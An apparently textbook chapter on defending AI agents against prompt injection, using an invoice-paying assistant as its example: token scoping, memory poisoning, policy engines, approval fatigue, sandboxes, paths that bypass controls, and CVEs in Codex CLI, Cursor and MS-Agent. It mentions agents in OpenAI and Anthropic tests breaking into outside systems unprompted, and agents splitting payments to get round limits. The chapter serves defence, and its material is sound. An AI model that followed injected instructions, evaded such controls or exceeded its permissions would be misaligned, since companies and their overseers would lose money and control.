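MCP's authorization specification applies OAuth to remote tool servers. In the November 2025 version, authorization is optional, but when a server uses it, the harness must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject any token that was not issued for it. If the manufacturer's currency converter sent its own token to the mail server, the mail server would have to refuse it. But if the converter somehow obtained a token issued for the mail server, the mail server would accept it.

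The specification also forbids a server from passing on the token it received. A payment server that needs to call the bank must get a separate token from it. If the payment server forwarded the harness's token, the bank would have to accept tokens meant for other services, and any other server holding such a token could call the bank too. The bank also couldn't tell from the token whether a request came from the harness or the payment server, which would make its records less useful after a theft.

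These rules limit where a token works, but anyone who steals one can still use it at its intended server until it expires. They also let the company decide how much a token permits, so one that allows unlimited payments can still comply. Under the specification, local servers that the harness starts on the same machine should not use this login procedure and should instead take their credentials from their environment, which the LiteLLM malware searched.

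### Filtering data before the model reads it

Suppose the manufacturer also lets staff ask the assistant questions about contracts and correspondence. A search program divides the documents into passages and stores them in an index. When someone asks a question, the program adds the best-matching passages to the prompt. If the program runs under a company-wide login, a junior clerk's question could bring up board papers that she can't open herself.

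Telling the model to keep those papers secret is not access control, because the text is still in the prompt and the instruction only makes the model less likely to reveal it. A model may keep a secret well, as Fernando Irarrázaval's assistant did through 6,000 hostile emails, but the company would be relying on its behaviour every time anyone asked a question. No question can extract the papers from the prompt if they were never put there.

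The search program should therefore store, with every passage, a list of the people who may read the original document. When the clerk asks a question, the program takes her identity from her login and searches only the passages she may read. It must not accept an identity that the model supplies, because an injected instruction could change that identity. One of the tools in Unit 42's investment assistant had a similar fault with customer identifiers.

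The access lists have to stay current. If a clerk moves to another department and loses access to a folder, the index must reflect that, or the assistant will keep showing her the folder's contents. Copies of data, including those in logs, need the same protection as the originals. LiteLLM reported in March 2026 that a logging fault could cause it to record request credentials in readable form. Administrators with access to its spending logs could see the credentials, as could anyone with access to the monitoring system that received the same data.

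Filtering by user protects employees' data from one another, but it does little against an outsider who deceives the assistant while it works for someone with broad access. EchoLeak took only data that the victim was entitled to read. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by also filtering by task. A clerk may be entitled to see all 300 suppliers' bank details, but paying one invoice requires only one record. If the lookup tool returns only the supplier named in the clerk's request, an injection in the invoice can expose only one set of bank details through that tool. Some developers also offer a "logged out" mode, in which an agent acts without the user's credentials. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this reduces the potential for data leaks.

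### Poisoned memory

Some harnesses let an agent save notes and add them to later prompts. Suppose a forged email claims that the steel supplier has changed banks. The assistant has no invoice to pay yet, but it saves the new account number in a note. When the session ends, the email is no longer in the prompt. Three weeks later, a clerk asks the assistant to pay a genuine invoice, and the harness loads the note. The model receives the false number in the assistant's own note, without the suspicious email it came from. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can keep acting on a false premise long after its source has gone, and that an attacker can also change an agent's memory gradually, which is harder to detect.

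A saved instruction also gives the attacker more chances. Suppose the model follows a particular planted instruction 0.2% of the time. If the instruction is in an email that the assistant reads once, the attacker has a 0.2% chance of success. If it is in a note that the harness loads every week with the supplier's invoice, the attacker gets 52 tries a year without sending another email. If the tries were independent, the chance of at least one success in a year would be 1 − 0.998^52, or 9.9%. They rarely are, so the true figure is probably lower.

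If the harness deleted notes after 30 days, it would load this one about four times, and the chance would fall to 0.8%. Expiry is much less useful against the false account number, because a single payment can cause the loss and the next invoice may arrive within a week. Expiry also deletes useful notes, so staff may be tempted to extend the 30-day limit.

Labelling each note with its source can stop the false payment if software enforces the label. The harness would record that the account number came from an outsider's email, and the payment service would refuse it. If the label is only more text in the prompt, the model can ignore it, as with spotlighting. The label must also carry over when notes are rewritten, so a summary of ten notes is untrusted if any of them came from an outsider. After a few months, most of the assistant's memory might carry that label, and the company would have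 to store outsiders' notes separately to keep any memory it could trust.

Staff could review notes before the harness saves them. A reviewer would probably notice an instruction to send contracts to a stranger, but a changed account number looks like an ordinary business fact unless she checks it with the supplier. She is unlikely to check every note that way if the assistant writes 40 a day. Review is more practical when the assistant saves few notes and each one identifies its source email or document, so that staff can find and delete everything that came from a forgery.

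The invoice assistant hardly needs free-form memory. It can store each clerk's preferences, such as the language of its replies, in fields that accept only a few fixed values. Account numbers belong in the supplier database, which staff change only after phoning the supplier. With this setup, the assistant would not remember that the steel supplier usually sends its credit notes late unless a clerk added that to the supplier's record.

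## Deciding each tool call as it is made

A token for a single payment limits what a deceived assistant can do, and a policy engine decides whether to issue it. The policy engine is software outside the model that checks each proposed tool call against written rules before the harness carries it out. An injected instruction can't change these rules, even if it changes which calls the model proposes.

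### Allow, ask or deny

A policy engine computes a function:

decision = *f*(tool, arguments, session state, rules)

The engine allows each tool call, denies it, or asks a person. It bases the decision on the tool name and arguments, which the model supplies, and on the session state, which is the engine's own record of earlier events, such as which documents the assistant has opened and how much it has paid out that day. The same inputs always give the same decision. The inputs don't include the model's reasons for the call, so a persuasive explanation can't change the decision.

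The manufacturer's finance director might settle on these rules for payments, with amounts in euros:

```
deny   if the account is not the one in the supplier's database record
deny   if the invoice is disputed
ask    if amount > 5000
ask    if paid_today_without_approval + amount > 20000
allow  otherwise
```

If several rules apply to a call, the engine applies the strictest one. It also denies any call to a tool that has no rules, so a newly connected tool cannot be used until someone writes rules for it.

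The first rule depends on provenance, the record of where a value came from. Some redesigned agents carry this information in labels, but an engine added to an ordinary agent has to work it out. It can record what each tool returned and search those records for the value. For an account number, it is simpler for the engine to open the supplier database itself and compare the number with the one listed for the supplier the clerk named. If it accepted any account number in the database, a forged invoice could send the steel supplier's money to one of the other 299 suppliers.

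The table shows what the engine would do with four proposals on the same day.

| Proposed payment | Already paid without approval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| €4,000 to the steel supplier's account on record | €0 | Allow |
| €4,000 to an account number from a forged PDF | €4,000 | Deny |
| €7,200 to the steel supplier's account on record | €4,000 | Ask |
| Five payments of €4,900 to a packaging supplier's account on record | €4,000 | Allow three, then ask |

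In the last row, a dishonest packaging supplier has split a false bill for €24,500 into five invoices. The rules permit each payment on its own. The first three bring the day's total to €18,700, and the fourth would take it to €23,600, so the engine asks the clerk. By then the company has lost €14,700. If the assistant had nothing else to pay, a patient supplier could send four such invoices a day and collect €98,000 in five working days without the engine asking the clerk. Checking the daily total only slows this fraud, but a rule that required a matching purchase order would stop it.

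The engine also has to add a payment to the total as soon as it allows the payment, without waiting for the bank to confirm it. Otherwise, if the total is €16,000 and two sessions each request €4,000 at the same time, the engine could allow both payments and exceed the limit.

### Rules about a single call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an engine whose rules refer to tool names and arguments. A rule might allow the payment tool only for amounts up to €5,000. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and the engine blocks any call that matches no rule. A rule can also specify whether, after refusing a call, the engine stops the agent, asks the user, or returns an error message so that the agent can try something else.

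A language model writes the rules for each task. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first set of rules lets the agent search only for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the model proposes also allowing the tools for reading mail and posting messages. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model narrows the rule so that messages can go only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, but no rule allows the agent to send email, so the engine blocks the call.

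This design is dangerous because the model that revises the rules also reads the hostile email. Progent therefore passes every revision to a solver, a program that can determine whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would not. If such a call exists, the revision needs approval; otherwise it takes effect automatically. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of revisions needed approval.

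### Rules about history

Rules that examine one call at a time can miss harm that comes from a combination of calls. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance guide that tells an agent to read a "deployment check" value from a file and put it in a DNS record, an entry in the internet's public directory of names. Both steps are routine, but the value is the server's access key, and whoever controls that part of the directory can read it. The invoice assistant could leak data in a similar way by looking up one supplier's bank details and then emailing them to another supplier.

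Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present an engine called FORGE for such cases. It records every message, tool call and result as an event, and links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Developers write rules in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. One rule reads:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
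```

The rule denies an action if it sends something to an outsider and depends on both untrusted content and confidential data. As with the labels in FIDES, both properties carry over to any later event that depends on this data. In a small test, an agent with only a written warning against leaking data sent top-secret files to an attacker in all five trials. With the rule in force, the agent leaked nothing and still completed a harmless version of the task every time.

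Like the FIDES policies, this rule can block harmless messages, because FORGE treats a model's output as dependent on everything in its prompt. For AgentDojo, the researchers wrote more selective rules that check whether the user asked for the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source.

### A token for each approved call

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) separates deciding whether to allow a call from enforcing that decision. The agent proposes a call and declares a purpose, such as paying a bill. One program, the engine, checks that the purpose is on the list for that tool, that the agent has completed any required earlier steps, and that sensitive arguments come from an acceptable source. If every check passes, the engine issues a signed token. In the paper's banking rules, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. A second program verifies the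 token before passing the call to the tool.

The model supplies the declared purpose, so the purpose is not evidence that the call is legitimate. The check on arguments provides more protection. The engine records which values appeared in trusted sources, such as the user's request, and which appeared in untrusted text. It rejects a payment if the recipient appeared only in untrusted text, but the payment can go ahead if the recipient is also in the user's request.

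### Comparing the evaluations

All three research groups tested their engines on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. The FORGE figures are for an agent that also used sandwiching.

| | Progent | FORGE | AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rules | Mostly GPT-4o, for each task | The researchers | The researchers, from the tool descriptions and user tasks |
| Attack success, without and with the engine | 39.9%; 1.0% | 14.1%; 0.9% | 45.6%; 5.1% |
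| Tasks completed without an attack | About the same | Fell from 83.7% to 62.5% | Fell by 3.1 points to 78.4% |
| Delay | The check, plus model calls to write and revise rules | Typically under 1 ms per check; average run rose from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds | Typically under 0.2 ms per check |

The final attack rates are a poor basis for ranking the engines, because the rates without protection differed so much between studies. Even without sandwiching, attacks on FORGE's unprotected agent succeeded only 25.2% of the time, compared with 39.9% and 45.6% in the other two studies. All three nominally used the same benchmark and model, so details of the set-up must have affected the results.

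Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao made a more direct comparison by running Progent themselves. Progent completed 68.0% of tasks without an attack and 59.6% under attack, while AgentCap completed 78.4% and 74.9%. But they wrote AgentCap's rules by hand, knowing the user tasks, while Progent generated its own, so the comparison is partly between handwritten and generated rules. They also ran each test only once.

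With the newer GPT-5.4, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 33.2% to zero in 949 runs, but the task completion rate without an attack fell by 7.2 percentage points. By the rule of three, the true success rate for attacks like these could still be as high as about 0.3%.

The checks take almost no time. Most of the delay in FORGE comes after a refusal, when the agent has to call the model again to find another way to do the task. Progent's model calls would probably also take much longer than its check.

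### Why a shell is harder to govern

These engines work best with typed tools, whose calls have named arguments in a fixed format. In a call to send_payment, an engine can check the account and the amount. A shell, which runs text commands on a computer, gives the engine much less information. The command to run a script contains only the script's name, but the script could read any file and send it anywhere.

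*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) shows that even the exact text of a command may not be enough to decide whether to allow it. An agent uploads a harmless status report to a website, then overwrites the report with a confidential inventory and runs the same upload command again. An engine should allow the first upload and deny the second.

Tether handles this by running each command in a disposable copy of the file system. It records the command's requests to the operating system and holds back any network traffic. From these records it works out which files the command read, wrote or tried to upload, and applies the rules to those effects. If the rules permit them, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards everything. In the example, copying the inventory marks the report as sensitive, so the second upload fails.

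The researchers report that Tether blocked every attack it could trace in two sets of coding tasks and raised false alarms on 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. Tether treats any script that reads one file and then writes another as having passed data between them, so some false alarms are inevitable. It can't follow data through a database in detail, but it can block access to the database altogether.

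A developer who gives an agent five typed tools doesn't need any of these mechanisms. The invoice assistant doesn't need a shell, and adding one would give it ways to contact the bank that the payment rules don't cover.

### Who writes the rules

The finance director knows which payments the company permits and the developers know what the tools do, so either can make mistakes that the other wouldn't notice. Even a small set of rules can contain a conflict. AgentCap includes a program that checks rules before they are used. In a customer-service example with eight permissions, it found that the agent could never delete a customer, because one rule required an earlier permission that another excluded.

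A model can draft rules fairly safely if it does so before reading anything from outsiders. Shi and colleagues found that Progent's first set of rules, based only on the user's request and the list of tools, alone reduced attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%. Later revisions are riskier. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could lead Progent to relax its own limits. The solver makes such a change visible, but somebody still has to refuse it. In the main tests, the researchers approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, and 1.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with none when a person reviewed the rules. The solver also allows any change that narrows the rules, so injected text could make the model withdraw a permission that the task needs.

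*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has a model draft all the rules before the agent goes into service. A solver then searches for situations in which the draft would allow something that a list of safety requirements forbids. The model revises the draft until the solver finds none, and administrators confirm the result. This catches contradictions and gaps, but only those that bear on a written requirement. If nobody wrote a requirement about purchase orders, the solver won't detect that the rules omit them. ActGov also uses a model while the agent works, to supply some of the facts that the rules need, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. An attacker who deceives that model can cause a wrong decision even if the rules are sound.

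Models can also misjudge what a tool does. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a model sort tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, so that one rule could cover every tool in a category. When a rule forbade a category, the system failed to block 14% of the tools that belonged to it and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rates for ordinary ones may be lower.

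The manufacturer could let a model translate the finance director's sentences into rules and then test the rules. It could try payments of €5,000.00 and €5,000.01 to check that the limit is in the right place, and run last year's payments through the rules to see how many genuine ones they would have refused.

### Wrongful refusals

With FORGE, the share of tasks completed fell by about 21 points, which shows how much work refusals can prevent. Under a stricter set of rules based on FIDES, agents completed only 33.2% of tasks, with nearly the same security. The difference between the two suggests that a company can recover much of the lost work by writing rules about particular tool-call arguments instead of blocking everything that follows an outsider's text.

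Zhang and colleagues had similar trouble with AGATE, which compares the text an agent sends with fragments of text it has read. AGATE blocked at least one step in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, because legitimate work often involves copying text. It also wrongly allowed calls when rewriting an argument removed the match. Account numbers are easier to check because a rewritten number no longer works.

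Refusals can also improve an agent's work. In simulated customer service for an airline, agents completed 81.5% of tasks with FORGE and 74.7% without it. The gain came from tasks in which FORGE had refused at least one call. The rules in this test contained the airline's own terms, such as who may cancel a booking, so a refusal could alert the agent to a mistake.

Whether a refusal helps depends partly on what the agent does next. Progent's standard error message includes the reason for the refusal and an instruction to "try other tools or arguments". This helps if the agent has made a mistake, but it could also encourage the agent to get round the rule. If the manufacturer simply denied payments above €5,000, an assistant trying to be helpful might split a €7,200 invoice into two payments. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends letting users distinguish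 between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

An attacker may also provoke refusals on purpose. AgentCap gives each agent a trust score that starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% with every refused call. After three refusals the score is 0.27, and the engine withdraws all the agent's permissions. This contains an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions, but a hostile email could also disable the invoice assistant by getting it to attempt three forbidden payments.

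### Harm within the rules

No engine can block a harmful call that its rules permit. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who persuades an agent to choose his product from several that the user would accept. The rules permit the purchase because it is the kind the agent is supposed to make. The packaging supplier's false invoices exploit the same gap. Where no rule can check a call against information that the attacker doesn't control, such as the purchase order, the company has to set the limits low enough that it can bear the loss.

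These engines also don't check text outside tool calls. The attacks that still succeeded against FORGE on AgentDojo involved the agent's final reply to the user. Some of those that succeeded against AgentCap did too, while others used an argument that the rules didn't restrict or a source that nobody had marked as untrusted.

An attacker who had read the rules would look for these openings, but few published tests include such an attacker. The main tests of FORGE and AgentCap used standard attacks. Shi and colleagues ran an adaptive attack aimed at users who approve the wrong changes, and report that Progent still greatly reduced its success rate. The lack of adaptive tests is less serious here than it was for filters, because rewording an injection can get it past a filter but can't turn a number from a PDF into the number in the database. An adaptive test of a policy engine would mainly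 show what the rules leave out and how easily an attacker can persuade a person to give approval.

### What the approver needs to see

When the engine decides to ask, the company's safety depends on a person who may have only a few seconds to decide, and many products give that person little help. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some show only a question such as "Allow this action?", and most show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the request for approval was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

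*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an approval request include a plain summary of the action, how easily it can be undone, the context, and buttons to approve, reject or modify it. If nobody answers, the agent should wait. For the €7,200 payment, the clerk should see the supplier's name, the payment amount beside the amount on the purchase order, the original invoice, and a note that the engine requires approval because the payment exceeds €5,000. The request should also warn her that the company may not be able to get the money back.

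The guide's suggested context includes the agent's reasoning, but if a forged invoice has misled the model, that reasoning may repeat the invoice's false claims. The engine should therefore fill in the screen from the tool call and the company's own records, and clearly separate anything the model wrote.

An approval should also cover only what the person saw. AGATE ties each approval to one session and to the exact arguments, with an expiry time and a limited number of uses. If the agent changes the recipient after the clerk has approved a payment, it has to ask again. AGATE accepts approvals only from the harness or from rules that the operator set in advance, so a claim in an email that the finance director has already approved a payment has no effect.

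### How often people approve

*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Some people stop reviewing altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports about files, users had approved actions automatically, in some cases because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

Yan measured how often people approve actions they didn't ask for. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 proposed actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group had to decide whether to approve each action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. A third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never"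 for each of four kinds of action.

| Arrangement | Requests per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 60% |
| A model refers some actions | 10.0 | 46.1% | 54% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 40% |

These rates don't measure habit directly. Some participants may have wanted the extra help, and at least 84% of each group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody's money was at risk. The group that answered the most requests approved the smallest share of unrequested actions, which doesn't fit the idea that every extra request makes people more careless. But the study took about 11 minutes, so it couldn't show what happens after months of daily requests.

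Letting people write their own rules did not help much, because they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and so put off most decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan doesn't establish why this group approved more than the others, and some of its participants were added later without random assignment.

The figures are still a reason not to rely on approval alone. If a clerk approved forged payments at the lowest of these rates, and each decision were independent, an attacker who triggered three requests would have a 79% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.597^3). Accounts staff who expect fraud should approve fewer forged payments, but the company would have to measure how many.

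### Which calls merit a question

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order of checks. The engine first blocks what is always forbidden, then allows what is low-risk, and refers the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how easily someone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. The assistant can file an invoice without asking because a misfiled invoice is easy to move, but it should ask before making a large payment, which is hard to recover.

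The person should also know something the engine doesn't. A clerk may know that the factory ordered extra steel last week, so she can judge an unusually large invoice. She can't tell by looking whether an account number on a well-made PDF is genuine, so the engine should deny the payment in that case rather than ask her.

Suppose the assistant makes 12 payments on an ordinary day, 10 of them for €1,500 and two above €5,000. The ten smaller payments add up to €15,000, within the daily total, so under the payment rules the clerk answers two questions instead of 12 and has time to open both invoices. If the company lowered the limit to €1,000 to be safer, she would have to answer all 12 questions again, most of them about payments she has approved many times before.

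Some products ask people fewer questions by having a model decide which calls to refer to them. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that Anthropic introduced Claude Code's Auto Mode partly for this reason. In Yan's simulation, the model referred all seven unrequested actions and cut the number of questions from 18 to 10. But that test contained no hostile text, and an attacker might deceive the screening model as well as the agent. A model is better suited to screening calls that the written rules would otherwise refer to a person than to screening payments that the rules can already decide.

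To check whether its clerks still read the requests, the manufacturer can add a forged one to the queue every few weeks and record how many of the forgeries they approve. The forged requests would use a payment tool that moves no money.

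## Blocking actions that bypass the check and responding to a compromise

A policy engine can refuse only the calls that reach it. Suppose a coding agent must run a project's tests before committing its changes. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ActPlane* that the agent can break this rule through a script it wrote earlier. The engine checks the command that starts the script, but not the commit that the script makes. The invoice assistant has no shell, but its tools are programs too, and they can open files and network connections that the payment rules don't cover.

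### Fifteen paths and eight placements

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths that an agent's action can take from the model's decision to its effect. It shows which paths a control can check from each of eight placements, one of which is no control. An action is "checked" if it passes through the point where the control is placed, "prevented" if something else, such as a firewall, blocks it, and "bypassed" otherwise. A checked action may still be harmful, because the control can wrongly allow it.

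In the table, a gateway is a program that inspects requests between the harness and its tool servers. The kernel is the core of the operating system and handles every program's requests to open a file, start another program or use the network.

| Where the control sits | Paths checked | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway to remote tool servers | 1 | The content of each request |
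| The same gateway, with direct outbound traffic blocked | 1, with another prevented | The same |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3, with another prevented | The same |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| The permission system and a gateway | 5 | Both sets of information |
| Policy engine inside the harness process | 5 | Argument values |
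| Kernel | 13 | Files, network addresses and process history, but no tool names |

The counts leave out paths whose result depends on the set-up. For example, when an agent hands work to a sub-agent, a control checks that work only if the sub-agent inherits the control's settings.

Five paths bypass every placement below the kernel, so combining those controls doesn't help:

- a tool's code, running inside the harness, opens a file or connection directly;
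- the agent's code contacts another program on the same machine, which acts for it or passes the request on;
- the agent submits a job to a scheduler or similar service, which runs it later;
- a program keeps running in the background after the tool call that started it has ended;
- a tool server sends a request back into the harness.

A control in the kernel could catch four of these, and also the scheduled job if its later actions pass a point the control monitors. But the kernel's records contain little context. They might show that a program connected to the bank, but not which supplier it was paying or how much. They also include activity by unrelated programs on the same machine. The manufacturer therefore still needs its payment rules at the tool call, where the account and amount are visible, and could use the kernel to detect any other program that contacts the bank.

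Toyoda and colleagues drew up the list of paths in discussion with two AI models, and there is no proof that it is complete. They also classified existing products by placement and found that gateways, which check the fewest paths, were the largest group.

### Measured runs

To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues ran the same 15 actions against controls in each placement. A program replayed the actions through a real harness without a language model, so every run was identical. A separate sensor recorded kernel activity, which the researchers compared with the control's own log. They counted an action as refused only if the kernel record showed no trace of it.

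Together, the harness's permission system and a Microsoft gateway checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and reading credentials, took effect unchecked. ActPlane, the kernel control by Zheng and colleagues, checked seven of those eight, allowing six and killing one program as it started. It missed all seven tool calls and a message sent by UDP, a network protocol that its hooks (the points in the kernel where a control attaches its checks) didn't fully cover. The figure of 13 paths is therefore a limit for the placement, not a description of any product.

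Together, the permission system and ActPlane would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, judging by their separate results. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining layers this way but didn't run that combination.

The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths: calls to remote tool servers, calls to local ones, direct operations by a tool's code, and direct network connections. The results for the other 11 paths come from analysis alone. The researchers also tested only one kernel product, and it failed to load on two of the kernel versions they tried. A company using such a control would need to check after each system update that it still works.

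The researchers confirmed this before each run by attempting an action that the policy had to refuse. They continued only when the refusal appeared in the log. The manufacturer could do the same every morning by having the harness propose a one-euro payment to an account that belongs to no supplier. The assistant would start only if the engine denied the payment and logged the denial.

### Enforcing rules in the operating system

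ActPlane attaches labels to processes, files and network connections, much as FIDES labels the data in an agent's prompt. If a program reads a file of passwords, the kernel labels that program, any program it starts and any file it writes. A rule can then stop programs with that label from connecting to the internet, however the agent started them. The agent also can't change rules loaded before it starts, so a hijacked agent can add restrictions but can't remove any.

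Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 38 rules from real software projects. For each rule, they prepared two action sequences that followed it and three that broke it: one directly through a tool call, one through a script, and one hidden in a file that looked harmless. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. A language-model filter, a pattern matcher and FIDES each detected between 34% and 40%, and almost none of the hidden ones. The researchers designed the test around indirect actions, so ActPlane's advantage would probably be smaller for an agent with a few typed tools and no shell.

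ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 compliant sequences, nearly always because a rule was too broad. The other three systems did so in 24 to 28. After a model revised the rules once, ActPlane detected 94.7% of violations, but the revision used evidence from the cases ActPlane had missed, so this figure is a poor predictor of its performance on new cases.

When ActPlane's refusals identified the broken rule and explained how to comply, the agent complied in 97.7% of detected cases, compared with 31.4% when it received only a generic error. These explanations help an agent that has made a mistake, but an agent following an attacker's instructions might use them to look for another way to perform the blocked action.

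ActPlane caused a small slowdown of 1.9% on replayed agent work and up to 8.4% on the heavier job of building the Linux kernel. However, it doesn't inspect the contents of files, and it doesn't protect against an attacker who takes over the kernel. A rule that looks for a particular program misses a different program that does the same thing, although the second program's file and network operations remain visible. Some rules kill a program only after the forbidden operation, which would be too late for a payment request that had already left the machine. Rules that protect money should block the operation before it happens.

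### Sandboxes and outbound traffic

A sandbox limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach, so it can stop actions that nobody thought to write a rule about. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that this works only if every relevant action has to pass through the sandbox. One of its examples, IronClaw, sandboxes tools that it calls directly, but not tools that it calls through an MCP server. Another, NemoClaw, puts the entire agent in a sandbox, which closes most such gaps.

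*SideKernel* (2026) classifies sandboxes by the location of their boundary. Some share the host computer's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let a program escape. Others confine code within the software that runs a particular programming language. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which puts another barrier between the agent and the host. Sandboxes that share the host's kernel can start very quickly, and *Sandlock* (2026) reports a delay of about five milliseconds. A company choosing between products could use the criteria in *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), which include each product's record of published flaws and how quickly its developers release fixes. *SideKernel* suggests that most people who use coding agents have no sandbox at all, though it describes its evidence as anecdotal.

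Blocking outbound traffic makes it harder for stolen data to leave. In the strict set-up in *Permission Denied* (2026), all of the agent's traffic has to go through a proxy program that allows connections only to 205 listed domains. A firewall rule rejects any traffic from the agent's user account that bypasses the proxy, including traffic from programs the agent started. If the rule covered UDP, it would stop the message that ActPlane missed. The agent also can't change system files or the user's home folder.

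The invoice assistant would need far fewer destinations: the model provider, the bank, the mail server and the supplier database. It could still do harm through any of them. The mail server delivers to anyone unless another rule limits the recipients, and EchoLeak's stolen data left through an approved domain. Sandlock can reduce this risk by restricting the agent to particular parts of a website. However, network rules can't verify that an invoice is genuine, so they wouldn't stop a fraudulent payment made through the permitted connection to the bank.

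Some sandboxes also let developers undo damage to files. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that run each task in a separate sandbox with its own snapshot of the files, so that developers can diagnose a failure and restore the earlier state. Restoring a snapshot can't recall a sent email or reverse a payment.

A boundary has to hold even when nobody is attacking. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describe how agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into outside organisations' systems with no attacker steering them.

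### Faulty boundaries and command lists

A sandbox can fail because its boundary is set incorrectly. Codex CLI, the version of OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's computer, was supposed to write only within the folder where the user had started the session. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could take the boundary from a folder name that the model had generated. The model could therefore change files and run commands outside the user's folder. The block on network access still worked, so an attacker would have needed another way to get data out. Version 0.39.0 fixed the flaw by basing the boundary on where the user started the session.

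OSV's *CVE-2025-55345* (2025) records a related flaw, in which Codex CLI followed links from the permitted folder to files outside it. A sandbox needs to check where a file really is, not just the path the agent gives. The invoice assistant would have a similar weakness if its policy engine let the model specify which supplier the clerk had named. An attacker could then choose the database record that the engine used to check the payment.

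Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has an allowlist of commands that the agent may run without asking. MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026) describes CVE-2026-22708, a flaw in versions before 2.3 that let some commands built into the shell run without being on the list and without the user's approval. An attacker could use injected text to make the agent run these commands and change environment variables, which are settings that other programs read, and so alter what a trusted command did. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Agent Security Paradox*, reports that the attack worked even when the allowlist was empty. A user could then approve a familiar command without any sign that its effect had changed. The official record listed no known exploitation when it appeared in January 2026.

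This was at least the third published way to bypass Cursor's allowlist. MITRE (2025) recorded one that version 1.3 fixed, and HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another in versions from 1.3.4 up to 2.0. The repeated failures suggest that shell text is inherently hard to check, because the same action can be written in many ways, and that the problem is more than a single coding mistake.

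MS-Agent, a framework for building agents, checked shell commands against a denylist, which blocks the commands it lists and allows all others. The CERT Coordination Center's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) explains that attackers could get past the list by rewording a forbidden command. Hostile text in a document could therefore lead the agent to run commands with all of its permissions. The centre notified the developer in January 2026 but had received no statement or fix when it published the flaw, CVE-2026-2256, in March.

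The centre recommends strict allowlists instead of denylists, along with sandboxes and narrow permissions. An allowlist is the better starting point because it should block anything its author didn't foresee, but Cursor's flaws show that it protects only if every command is checked against it. The centre also advises using MS-Agent only where the content it reads is trusted, validated or sanitized, which a company could hardly guarantee for invoices from strangers.

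### What the logs must hold

When a control fails, the company has to reconstruct what happened using only the records it was already keeping. The Frontier Model Forum describes the harness as a natural place to log an agent's actions because they pass through it. Actions on the five bypass paths may not pass through the harness, so the manufacturer also needs records from the operating system, the network and the bank.

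| Record | What it should contain | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Task | An identifier, the clerk, the time and her exact request | Who asked for what? |
| Model input | Every email, PDF, supplier record, note and error message, with its source and a hash | What could have influenced the payment? |
| Versions | The model, instructions, tool descriptions and payment rules in use | Is the same weakness still there? |
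| Tool call | The tool's name, exact arguments and result | What did the model request, and what happened? |
| Decision | The rule, the values it compared, and what any approver saw | Why did the payment go ahead? |
| Credential | The token's identifier, permissions and expiry time, but never the token itself | What else could a thief have done? |
| Effect | The bank's reference number, sent emails, and old and new database values | What does the company have to reverse? |
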